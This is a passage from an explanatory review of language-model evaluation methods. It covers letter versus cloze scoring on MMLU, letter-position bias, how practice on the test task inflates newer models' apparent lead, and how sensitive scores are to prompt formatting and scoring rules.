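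Models did less well on a separate benchmark. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) describes 360 nested sentences at six levels of complexity, with 9,720 questions. Each plausible sentence is paired with an implausible one that has the same grammar. The six models tested did worse as complexity increased, and the gap between their scores on plausible and implausible sentences widened to a median of more than 25 points. Both versions have the same format, so lack of practice with it cannot easily explain the gap. The models were apparently relying in part on what usually happens in the world. Millière points out that the case for fair comparison applies to high scores as well as low ones, since a model may succeed by using a shortcut or fail because the task is unfamiliar.

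### Preparing people for a fair comparison

Millière and Rathkopf argue that people and models should face similar demands, including similar instructions, examples and motivation. Equal preparation does not always favour the models. Lappin describes a 2026 study by Ilinykh and colleagues in which people and five models wrote stories about the same film images from the same instructions. On a combined measure of coherence, people averaged 0.50 and the best models 0.45. When both groups received longer instructions, people scored 0.48 and the best model 0.46.

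Readers can judge whether preparation was equal only if researchers describe it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. Developers who follow it report how many people provided the human baseline, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what conditions they worked under. They also report important differences between the human and AI tests, which would include giving people 40 training trials and the model none. The standard covers disclosure, so a developer can meet it and still run an uneven comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM and found that they included many of the recommended details inconsistently and a few not at all.

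Testing models without practice makes sense when the goal is to measure adaptability, because coping without practice is itself an ability. An office assistant that needs worked examples for every new form is less useful than one that doesn't. But people must then be tested without practice too. The Italian students' results don't show that humans can handle nested sentences unprepared, because the students had 40 training trials per session and feedback throughout. Even with that help, they seem to have started near chance on the hardest structures.

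"Without practice" means different things for people and models. Adults in an experiment have had years of school tests, a base model has had only its training text, and a model trained to follow instructions has already seen many questions and answers. Researchers could report accuracy for both people and models on the first trial and after each further block of examples. First-trial accuracy would show how well each performs on a new task, and the later figures would show how much of the initial difficulty practice removes.

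## Multiple-choice letters and the MMLU benchmark

Unequal practice can distort comparisons between language models as much as comparisons between models and people. The most thorough evidence comes from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of 14,042 test questions in 57 subjects, each with four options labeled A to D. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call it one of the two most influential benchmarks of 2022 to 2024. They found that practice accounts for most of the lead newer models had over older ones.

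### One question scored two ways

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, shows the two main ways of scoring such a question. The example question is whether the Earth's core is mostly basalt, iron, magma or quartz.

In letter scoring, the prompt lists the four options and ends with "Answer:". The evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. In cloze scoring, the evaluator leaves out the list and computes the probability the model assigns to the text of each option, such as "basalt" or "iron", after "Answer:". Longer texts tend to be less probable because they contain more to predict, so evaluators often divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of characters.

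The figures below are invented, and show how a weak model might respond:

| Option | Probability of the letter | Log probability of the text | Characters, with the space before | Log probability per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. basalt | 0.31 | −5.6 | 7 | −0.80 |
| B. iron | 0.27 | −2.5 | 5 | −0.50 |
| C. magma | 0.24 | −4.2 | 6 | −0.70 |
| D. quartz | 0.18 | −6.3 | 7 | −0.90 |

The model gets the question wrong when scored on letters, because A has the highest probability, but right with cloze scoring, because iron has the highest figure in the last column (−0.50). It associates iron with the Earth's core but can't reliably choose the matching letter, B.

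Dividing by length does not help when an option is improbable because of its wording, such as "whirlpool bath" instead of "bathtub". For tests with many such options, Gu and colleagues take the option's log probability after the question and subtract its log probability after "Answer:" alone. The difference measures how much the question raised the option's probability.

Cloze scoring can't handle an option such as "none of the above", because the prompt doesn't include the other options. It also understates strong models' ability. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama 3 70B scored 93.7 percent with letters and 69.0 percent with cloze scoring. But the eight weakest of the 15 base models that Gu and colleagues tested scored close to chance with letters and above chance with cloze scoring.

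Gu and colleagues therefore recommend scoring every base model both ways and keeping the better result. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the open model OLMo 2, follows this rule. Each model's score comes from the format in which it does better, so two models in the same column of a results table may have answered in different formats.

### Learning to use the letters

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) measures skill at answering with letters almost in isolation. Its prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours as options. Every model tested was right 100 percent of the time when it could write the colour, so any errors with letters come from failing to match the colour to its letter. In the score formula from the first section, ability *a* is 1, so the score depends only on *f*, the chance of using the format correctly.

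They gave this test to copies of OLMo 7B saved at different stages of training. Accuracy went from near chance to near 100 percent between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, even though the model still did badly on harder questions. Gu and colleagues saw a similar change on MMLU itself, where a related OLMo model scored at chance when answering with letters until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its cloze scores had been informative well before that. Later in training, the letter scores overtook the cloze scores, which levelled off.

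Wiegreffe and colleagues relabelled the answer options Q, Z, R and X and examined the successive layers of computation that produce an answer. In models from the OLMo and Qwen families, the middle layers first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not among the options, and only late layers switched to the new labels.

### Why a weak model favours one letter

A model that can't match options to letters still gives each letter some probability, so a general preference for one letter can decide its answer. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found such preferences across 20 models. On 1,000 MMLU questions, with each letter correct equally often, Llama-30B chose A 34.6 percent of the time and D 15.8 percent. When Zheng and colleagues rearranged the options so that A was always correct, Llama-30B's MMLU score rose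 from 53.1 to 68.2 percent, higher than GPT-3.5-turbo's 65.3 percent on the same rearranged test. Llama-30B's score fell from 53.1 to 41.2 percent when D was always correct.

The preference could be for the letter A or for whatever comes first in the list. Zheng and colleagues tested this by measuring GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C and D, then taking the standard deviation of the four rates. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points in the ordinary format. Shuffling the labels, so that B might mark the first option, left it at 5.1. Removing the labels and asking for the text of the option cut it to 1.0, so this model's bias came mainly from the letters. Some other models kept a clear bias without labels, so position matters too.

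One common explanation for the preference for A is that "A" appears more often than "D" in English text, as *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe the preference as particularly strong in small models, so frequency may well matter for them. But it can't be the full explanation, because GPT-3.5-turbo chose C most often, and Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern even among models in the same family with the same training data. The pedagogical study also found that some models avoided D instead of favouring A.

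Zheng and colleagues correct for the bias by treating the observed probability of a letter as a product:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option)

The prior is the model's general preference for the letter, and the belief is the probability it assigns to the option itself. The method estimates the prior by moving the options of a few questions through all the positions and measuring which letters the model favours regardless of content. Suppose the weak model in the table has priors of 0.36, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.20 for the four letters. Dividing its letter probabilities by these priors gives 0.86 for basalt, 1.35 for iron, 1.00 for magma and 0.90 for quartz, so the corrected answer is iron.

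Solved examples in the prompt sometimes reduce the bias, but they can also change its direction. Llama-30B was biased against C with no examples and towards C with five. Telling GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order also did little to reduce its bias.

### Older and newer models at equal compute

These results show that models have to learn the letter format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked how much comparisons between models are distorted when some have learned it better than others. They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after.

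They chose this date because that is when developers' reports begin to mention training on the test task. For example, Qwen's developers added instruction data to their initial training text, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of theirs to resemble question answering. Moving the date by two months in either direction did not change the findings.

The newer models might simply have had more computing power behind them. To allow for that, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted this equation to the scores:

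A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy, and r is the accuracy of random guessing, 0.25 on MMLU. C is the computation used in the initial training, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The constant c is the value of log C at which models start to beat chance, and α is how steeply accuracy rises after that. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones at equal compute. The equation assumes this lead is the same for small and large models.

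Newer models initially led older ones by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material and tested them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Many older models that had scored at chance gained more than ten points, while newer models gained little. The difference between the two groups shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

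| Comparison at equal compute | Gap on MMLU (points) | Gap on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer and older models, all fine-tuned | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Older models with and without fine-tuning | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after fine-tuning both | Under 1 | Under 1 |

The last two rows come from an experiment that used only older models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues left one copy of each model alone and fine-tuned another, which produced gaps slightly larger than those between older and newer models. Fine-tuning both groups further removed the gaps. This shows that practice can create a gap of the observed size, and that the adjustment can remove a gap known to come from practice.

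They also trained a program to tell older models from newer ones by their compute and score. On GSM8K it was right 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. After the older models were fine-tuned, its success rate dropped to 52.5 percent.

### The same questions with and without letters

In a second check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept the questions but changed the format. Evaluators usually score ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, by the cloze method. With that method, newer models had no significant lead over older ones at equal compute. When the researchers listed the options with letters, as in MMLU, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Fine-tuning all models on the 100,000 multiple-choice questions removed this lead. When the researchers scored MMLU by the cloze method, the newer models' lead there also disappeared.

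Contamination should produce a different pattern. A model that had memorised the questions and answers of ARC-Challenge should assign a higher probability to the text of the correct answer, so its advantage should also appear in cloze scoring. Training older models on other questions should not close the gap, since those questions don't contain the memorised answers. The same fine-tuning removed the newer models' lead on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions whose makers restrict access to guard against contamination.

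However, a model could have memorised a question together with its lettered answers, and that memory might help only in the lettered format. Elhelo and colleagues found that a model can retrieve a fact in one format and miss it in another, which makes this more plausible. But such memorisation would not explain why practice on unrelated questions lets older models catch up.

The cloze results are also weaker evidence than they seem. Gu and colleagues found that cloze scores level off as models get stronger, so two strong models could score about the same even if one knows more. The fine-tuning results avoid this problem because the models were still answering with letters when the gap closed.

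### Rankings and sudden jumps in ability

Practice changed the order of the models as well as their scores. After fine-tuning, models moved an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking of 56 and 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, with largest moves of 16 and 21 places. As released, the Qwen 1.5 models looked much better than the Pythia models, which scored no higher than chance on MMLU at any size. After fine-tuning, both families' scores followed nearly the same trend as compute increased. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also compared the best accuracy available at each level of compute before and after November 2023, and found that fine-tuning cut the apparent progress to about a sixth of its original size.

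The newer models may still have been better in practice. Llama 3 8B matched Llama 2 70B with similar training compute because its developers trained a much smaller model on much more text. A smaller model takes far less compute to run, and a comparison at equal training compute leaves that advantage out.

The findings also bear on emergence, the pattern in which models score at chance up to a certain scale and then improve quickly. Without fine-tuning, the older models began to beat chance on MMLU at around 10²² operations of training compute, the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they began to beat chance at around 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the scale of Pythia 410M and about a seventeenth of the compute. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63 percent of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 95 percent after.

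The formula for the score suggests why. If f is close to zero, a model scores at chance however much it knows. If f then rises within a short stretch of training, as it did in OLMo, the model can seem to gain several years' worth of school knowledge at once. Cloze scores, which don't depend on this skill, rose more smoothly.

Some researchers have attributed emergence to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit to a model that is getting closer to the answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found a jump on MMLU with the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the model's probabilities. A jump would be expected if the letters are the obstacle, because a model that can't match options to letters gives the correct letter a probability of about a quarter on average, so a finer measure would detect nothing more.

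Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turned the effect into a forecasting method. They fine-tuned partly trained copies of the OpenLLaMA models on varying numbers of examples. Instead of compute, they measured a model's strength by its loss, the size of its errors in predicting ordinary text. More examples allowed weaker models to beat chance, and the threshold followed the curve

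E = k·(log D)^p + m

where D is the number of examples, E is the loss at which models start to improve, and k, p and m are constants fitted to the data. Following the curve back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast of when models will beat chance without fine-tuning. In some cases it worked for models with up to four times the compute of those used to fit the curve.

The smallest training sets that lifted models above chance often had only a few hundred examples, which can hardly teach 57 subjects. This suggests that the models were learning the answer format. However, MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues trained on its test questions and measured accuracy on its separate validation questions. Because both come from the same benchmark, models may also have learned some of the subject matter from the larger training sets.

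### What the fine-tuning result assumes

Nobody can observe how much practice a developer has already given a model, so the causal argument of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues relies on fine-tuning to bring all models to the same level. This works only if practice eventually stops helping, because otherwise models that started with more practice would still be ahead. Practice after the initial training must also have much the same effect as practice mixed into it. The close match between fine-tuned older models and newer ones supports both assumptions but doesn't prove them.

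Heavy fine-tuning might also damage the better models or reduce real differences between models. At the standard learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model, fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and several other newer models, but no older ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a lower rate for these models. They also tried giving every newer model its best rate and did not adjust the older ones, and the MMLU gap was still only half a point.

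When the researchers divided the models by language instead of date, those trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning removed these gaps too, a result that fits either view. But it did not remove every difference between models, since compute predicted accuracy more closely after fine-tuning than before, and large and small models remained far apart.

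The finding of no significant difference is also less precise for GSM8K than for MMLU. In a second statistical model, the estimated lead that practice did not explain was close to zero on both tests, with a standard error of 0.9 points on MMLU and 3.2 on GSM8K. The 95% confidence intervals therefore include differences of up to nearly 2 points on MMLU and about 6 on GSM8K.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question instead of four, the same fine-tuning reduced the newer models' lead by only 19 percent. Most of the training questions had four options, so the models had little practice with the letters after D. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed six wrong options from each question, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. This supports the idea that practice is specific to the format, but some of the lead remained, and the newer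 models may really have been better at these questions.

### Whether the practice teaches only the format

Part of the older models' gain could come from learning the science, history and law in the hundred thousand exam questions. In that case, training on multiple-choice letters should also improve answers in other formats.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They used language models to rewrite each of 11,842 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, in four formats. They then fine-tuned GLM4-9B, an open model, on some of the questions and tested it on others. One version trained only on the letter format. Another trained on the same number of examples, but with 30 percent of the questions in all four formats.

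| Training | Letters | True or false | Fill in the blank | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Letters only | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% |
| Mixed formats | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% |

Practice with letters raised the letter score by 5.5 points, left open-answer scores unchanged and slightly lowered fill-in-the-blank scores. This is close to the result expected if the training had taught only the format. Learning the format may involve more than learning to read labels, since a model can also learn to compare options and rule some out.

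The experiment does not settle the question for the 56-model study. Liu and colleagues trained on their data once with small adjustments, while Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained on theirs three times, with a higher learning rate for most models. GLM4-9B could also use letters fairly well already, unlike many of the older models. A more direct test would train the older models on the 100,000 questions and then score them on MMLU by the cloze method. If they had learned only to use letters, their cloze scores should stay about the same.

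The case for format familiarity as the explanation is much weaker on GSM8K. Its problems have no lettered options, so the model has to work out a number. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model how to lay out its final answer, but it also teaches the model to break a problem into steps and choose the next calculation. Those skills are a large part of what GSM8K is meant to measure. The result shows that newer models' lead in mathematics depended on practice with similar problems, which "training on the test task" describes more accurately than "format familiarity" does.

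### Lettered tests in 2026

Researchers still use lettered tests in 2026, but with more reservations about what the scores mean. Liu and colleagues call multiple choice a standard way to test language models, but say that accuracy depends on both what a model knows and how well it can use that knowledge in a given format. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what models know about the foundations of early literacy, includes both lettered questions and questions with answers of one to three words. If a program can't find the letter in a reply, a second language model judges which option the tested model chose. This helps keep correct answers from being marked wrong because the program couldn't read them.

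According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, the size of letter bias is well established, but its direction is disputed. The companies that host commercial models rarely reveal the probabilities behind an answer, so evaluators usually can't use cloze scoring or corrections that depend on those probabilities. *GYROval* concludes that the only workable remedy for these models is to ask each question with its options in different orders. Rotating four options so that each appears once in every position takes four runs, while testing every possible order takes 24.

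Difficulty with the letters probably matters little for today's leading models. Many small models from 2024 had perfect or nearly perfect scores on the colour questions of Wiegreffe and colleagues, so much stronger models are unlikely to give wrong answers because they fail to match an option to its letter. The problem remains for small base models and for models early in training, which developers compare when they decide what data to use. Larger models are less sensitive to a change of format, but it still affects them. Of the questions that the 32-billion-parameter GLM4 answered correctly in at least one of Liu and colleagues' four formats, it answered only 29 percent correctly in all four. Guessing lowers that figure, because a lucky true-or-false answer is enough to count a question as answerable.

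## Punctuation, spacing and wording of the prompt

Answer letters are one small part of a prompt. Evaluators also have to choose the punctuation, spacing, capitals and wording around each question, and they often give these little thought. The following two prompts ask the same thing:

```
Question: How long is the Danube? Answer:
QUESTION - How long is the Danube? ANSWER -
```

A person would answer both the same way. But Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that changes this small could move the accuracy of open models by tens of percentage points. In their examples below, the dots stand for the question and answer text.

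| Change | First version | Accuracy | Second version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the colons | `passage:…` `answer:…` | 4.3% | `passage …` `answer …` | 82.6% |
| Remove a space | `input:: …` `output:: …` | 41.8% | `input::…` `output::…` | 61.6% |
| Capitals to small letters | `COMMENT: …` `ANSWER: …` | 61.4% | `comment: …` `answer: …` | 71.4% |
| Small letters to capitals | `Passage : …` `Answer : …` | 37.2% | `PASSAGE : …` `ANSWER : …` | 44.1% |

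Capitals lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. In the first row's task, the model sorts short passages into four kinds of stereotype. Random guessing would score about 25 percent if the four kinds were equally common. The model scored 4.3 percent, probably because it kept choosing the same wrong label, much as weak models favour one letter in a multiple-choice test.

### How FormatSpread finds the best and worst formats

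Sclar and colleagues wrote a program, FormatSpread, that generates equivalent formats and searches them for the best and the worst. It treats a format as a series of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a place for the text. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same fields with the same descriptors in the same order. They may differ in separators, spacing, capitals and list labels, such as "(A)", "[A]" or "I.". Further rules exclude combinations that people would be unlikely to write. The solved examples in the prompt and their order stay the same across formats.

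The spread is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. Measuring it exactly for 320 formats and 2,500 questions requires 800,000 answers. FormatSpread avoids most of this work by using Thompson sampling. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution, called a Beta distribution, over the format's possible accuracy. If the initial guess is 50 percent, represented by Beta(5, 5), and the model then answers 12 of 20 questions correctly in that format, the distribution becomes Beta(5 + 12, 5 + 8), or Beta(17, 13), with a mean of 17/30 ≈ 0.57.

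In each round, the program draws one random value from every format's distribution and tests the format with the highest draw on a new batch of questions. Formats that have done well tend to get high draws, but so do some that the program has hardly tested, because their distributions are wide. Halfway through the budget, the program switches to testing the format with the lowest draw, to find the worst one. The program came within 2 points of the true spread using 5 percent of the 800,000 answers.

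Sclar and colleagues measured spreads on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With only ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points and the largest, on LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. The true spreads are at least this large, because trying more formats cannot narrow the range.

Larger models and more examples did not remove the effect. On LLaMA-2-70B, with 320 formats and one solved example, the median spread was 17 points. With five examples, a quarter of the tasks still had spreads of 31 points or more. Models trained to follow instructions were sensitive too. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points, but the spread on its worst task was 56 points.

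### Why using the same format for every model is not enough

The choice of format can change how models rank, because a format doesn't affect every model's score equally. Sclar and colleagues found that when one format was worse than another for LLaMA-2-7B, it was also worse for LLaMA-2-13B only 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They also compared LLaMA-2-13B with LLaMA-2-70B. When one model led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14 percent probability that the other would lead by at least 2 points in a different format.

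This weak agreement also counts against a simple explanation based on familiarity. Two sizes of the same model were presumably trained on much the same text. If formats worked better because they were common in that text, both sizes should do best with the same formats.

Rewording the instructions has similar effects. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on 39 tasks with many versions of each instruction. For most tasks, GPT-3.5 wrote the new versions and people removed the faulty ones, leaving about 175 to 240 per task. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in requests for a word without a certain letter lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by 28 points on average, but raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's accuracy by 46 points. For 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written versions, at least one pair of instructions produced model rankings that disagreed more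 than they agreed.

One of their examples suggests that low scores did not always reflect a lack of ability. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had to say which of two words rhymed with a third. It scored 8 percent when a comma came before the two options and 85 percent when a colon did. Guessing would score 50 percent, so at 8 percent the model may often have replied with something other than either word, or in a form that the scoring script could not read.

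### Right answers that a scoring rule marks wrong

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity is an artifact of how answers are scored. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of the benchmarks were multiple-choice (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond) and three required written answers (NarrativeQA, MATH and SimpleQA). Each benchmark had 12 prompt templates, which differed in wording, in how they asked for the answer and, for multiple choice, in whether the options were labelled with letters or numbers.

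They scored the answers first with the usual fixed rules and then with a grading model, a second language model that is given the question, the correct answer and the reply, and labels the reply right or wrong. SimpleQA had no usual rule, so they scored it with the grading model alone.

NarrativeQA shows how a fixed rule can go wrong. Its usual score counts the words that the reply and the correct answer have in common. Suppose the correct answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years". One of the two words in the reply matches, so precision is 1/2. One of the two words in the correct answer appears in the reply, so recall is also 1/2. The score is

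F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.5

The reply "It was fifty years" has a precision of 1/4 and scores 0.33. Under an exact-match rule, both replies would score zero. If the model writes "50" in response to one prompt and "fifty" in response to another, its score changes even though its answer is the same.

Hua and colleagues measured how similar the models' rankings were across prompts, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two prompts produce the same ranking.

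| Benchmark | Fixed rule | Grading model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The starting figure for NarrativeQA is uncertain because the paper gives 0.40 in its text but 0.59 in a table. The first four rows each compare only four models, so the measure is coarse. Swapping two neighbouring models in a ranking of four lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. On GPQA Diamond, the ranking varied a good deal between prompts even with a grading model.

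The scores themselves became much steadier with the grading model. Under the fixed rule, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 percent across prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The grading model reduced the standard deviation to half a point. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, it fell from 14 points to 2, so the improvement doesn't depend on newer models. On MATH, where the fixed rule recognises equivalent expressions, its results were as stable as the grading model's.

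In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) isolated the scorer's effect more directly by scoring the same replies in two ways. The first program took the first character of a reply as the chosen letter. With this program, five small models averaged 80 percent on ARC-Challenge across four ordinary prompts. When a fifth prompt asked them to reason first, accuracy fell to 14 percent because replies began with words such as "Looking" or "First". A second program, which searched the same replies for phrases such as "Final answer: C", recovered 94 percent of the loss.

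The results of Sclar and colleagues also depend on the scoring rule. The figures at the start of this section come from comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. When they checked whether the written reply began with the right answer, accuracy on the stereotype task was 61 percent with colons and 33 percent without, the opposite of the earlier result. Under this second rule, accuracy rose and fell with the share of replies that matched any valid answer, right or wrong.

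However, unreadable replies can't explain the spreads that Sclar and colleagues found by comparing probabilities, since that method always produces a valid answer. Hua and colleagues also count this method among the rigid rules. Several of their templates asked for a sentence such as "The answer is [choice]", and the probability of a letter at the start of the reply may be a poor predictor of which letter the model would write at the end. Whether a large spread in such probabilities is a fault in the model or in the measurement depends on how people will use the model, and most users read what it writes.

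### What a grading model might hide

A grading model that was too lenient would also make scores look stable, because it would accept vague, wrong answers under every prompt. Hua and colleagues checked for this by asking three students to mark 600 answers per benchmark. Agreement between the students' majority and the grading model was 0.92, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On NarrativeQA it was 0.67, but there the students agreed with each other only slightly more (0.69). The check covered one tested model per benchmark, so it can't rule out leniency towards the other models.

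The students' marks also show real changes that the averages hide because gains and losses largely cancel. For 73 percent of the questions, the answers to all 12 prompts were equally right or equally wrong. Correctness varied with the prompt for the other 27 percent, and for 48 percent of the questions in GPQA Diamond. Some of these changes may come from guesses on questions the model could not answer.

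A grader that looks only at meaning also misses errors of form. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026), which tests models as assistants, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro often scored zero on tasks that required exact formatting or exact counts. A lenient grader might have given it credit for the content. Evaluators can report both a strict score and a graded one, and the gap between them shows how much of its score a model loses to errors of form. Graders are also sensitive to the wording of their own instructions.

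### Whether practice makes models less sensitive

Solved examples in the prompt are a kind of practice, but they also require another formatting choice, which is how to separate them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 different characters as separators. On MMLU, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 18 to 29 points higher with the best character than with the worst. For GPT-4o the difference was 46 points, from 33 percent with "?" to 79 percent with "@". On two classification tasks, increasing the number of examples from two to ten did not remove the effect.

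Su and colleagues then fine-tuned a small Llama model on conversations with varying separators, but this did not help either. They suspect this was because the training data contained no solved examples. If so, the model never practised the layout that causes the problem, and the result is only weak evidence about whether practice on that layout could help.

Naming the separator in one added line of the prompt worked better. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average MMLU accuracy across all the separators from 50 to 64 percent. Apparently, the model had been failing to detect where one example ended and the next began, and the added line helped correct this without further training.

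Training models to follow instructions gives them much broader practice, with many tasks and wordings. According to *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), almost all models with such training were less sensitive to the prompt on ARC than their base models. But earlier work reviewed in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that these models do consistently worse on valid wordings absent from their training. Familiarity therefore explains the effects of wording better than those of punctuation, where two models from the same family hardly agree on which formats are good.

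### Scoring a model over many prompts

Evaluators can reduce their dependence on a single prompt without training any model. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of accuracy over plausible formats. Mizrahi and colleagues prefer to choose a measure according to its use. A company that will build one fixed prompt into its product needs the score of the best prompt, checked on new questions. A developer presenting a new model should report the average over prompts. For a product in which users write some of the prompts, they suggest a combined score:

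combined = best × (1 − (best − average))

On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 0.74 with its best instruction but averaged 0.17 across instructions. Its combined score, which multiplies the best score by one minus the gap between the best and the average, is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.32.

Testing every prompt on every question is costly. PromptEval, a method that Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimates the scores from a small sample of answers. It borrows a model from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the prompt and the question:

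P(prompt i gets question j right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

Here θᵢ measures how well prompt i works and βⱼ measures how hard question j is. If θ is 1 and β is 0.2, the chance of a correct answer is 69 percent. For a harder question with β = 2, it falls to 27 percent. The method tests each prompt on a few questions, chosen so that all prompts and questions appear about equally often, then fits θ and β to the results. In a more advanced version, θ depends on features of the prompt's text, so results from one prompt help estimate θ for similar prompts.

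A prompt's estimated score combines the answers that the evaluators observed with predictions for the rest. Suppose they tried a prompt on 20 of 100 questions and the model got 14 right. If the formula predicts an average of 60 percent on the other 80 questions, the estimate is (14 + 48)/100 = 62 percent. Repeating this for every prompt gives the distribution of scores. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading its median as typical performance, its 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and its 5th percentile as what an inexperienced user might get. On MMLU, they estimated the distribution over 100 prompts using about as many answers as it takes to test two prompts in full. Estimating the extremes took more data than estimating the median.

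The formula assumes that the same questions are hard whatever the prompt. Elhelo and colleagues found an interaction between fact and format, which suggests that this is only roughly true. The method's errors on individual questions may cancel out in a prompt's total score, but it is poor at predicting which questions a model will get wrong with a new prompt.

Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 prompts. Within a single subject, accuracy typically varied by about 10 points across prompts, but it varied much less when averaged over all 57 subjects. Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every prompt. The top of a ranking based on a broad benchmark can therefore be fairly stable, but results for one subject, such as law or chemistry, depend much more on the prompt.

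Averaging scores across prompts doesn't correct the errors of a faulty scoring program. If Karmakar and Chatterjee had averaged the scores from all five prompts using their original program, the models' mean accuracy on ARC-Challenge would have been about 67 percent instead of 80. Evaluators therefore need to check that the program can read the replies to each prompt before they combine the scores. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), a study of four models and 140,000 replies, likewise found that whether a program could read the answers strongly affected the differences in accuracy.

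### Frontier models in 2026

In tests from 2026, rewording a prompt often changed a frontier model's average score by a point or less, but some combinations of model, task and prompt still produced differences of tens of points. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt simply asked for the answer, another described an expert tutor and a procedure to follow, and a third required a reply of only a letter. The accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro varied by at most 0.8 points across prompts.

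These models scored about 98 percent, which leaves little room for change. But two small models that scored around 57 and 63 percent varied by only 1.3 and 1.5 points, so high scores probably don't fully explain the small variation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also varied little in *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026), coming within 5 percent of the right value in 37 to 38 percent of electrical grid problems with each of four prompt formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results varied more, and its best format changed when the researchers drew a new set of problems.

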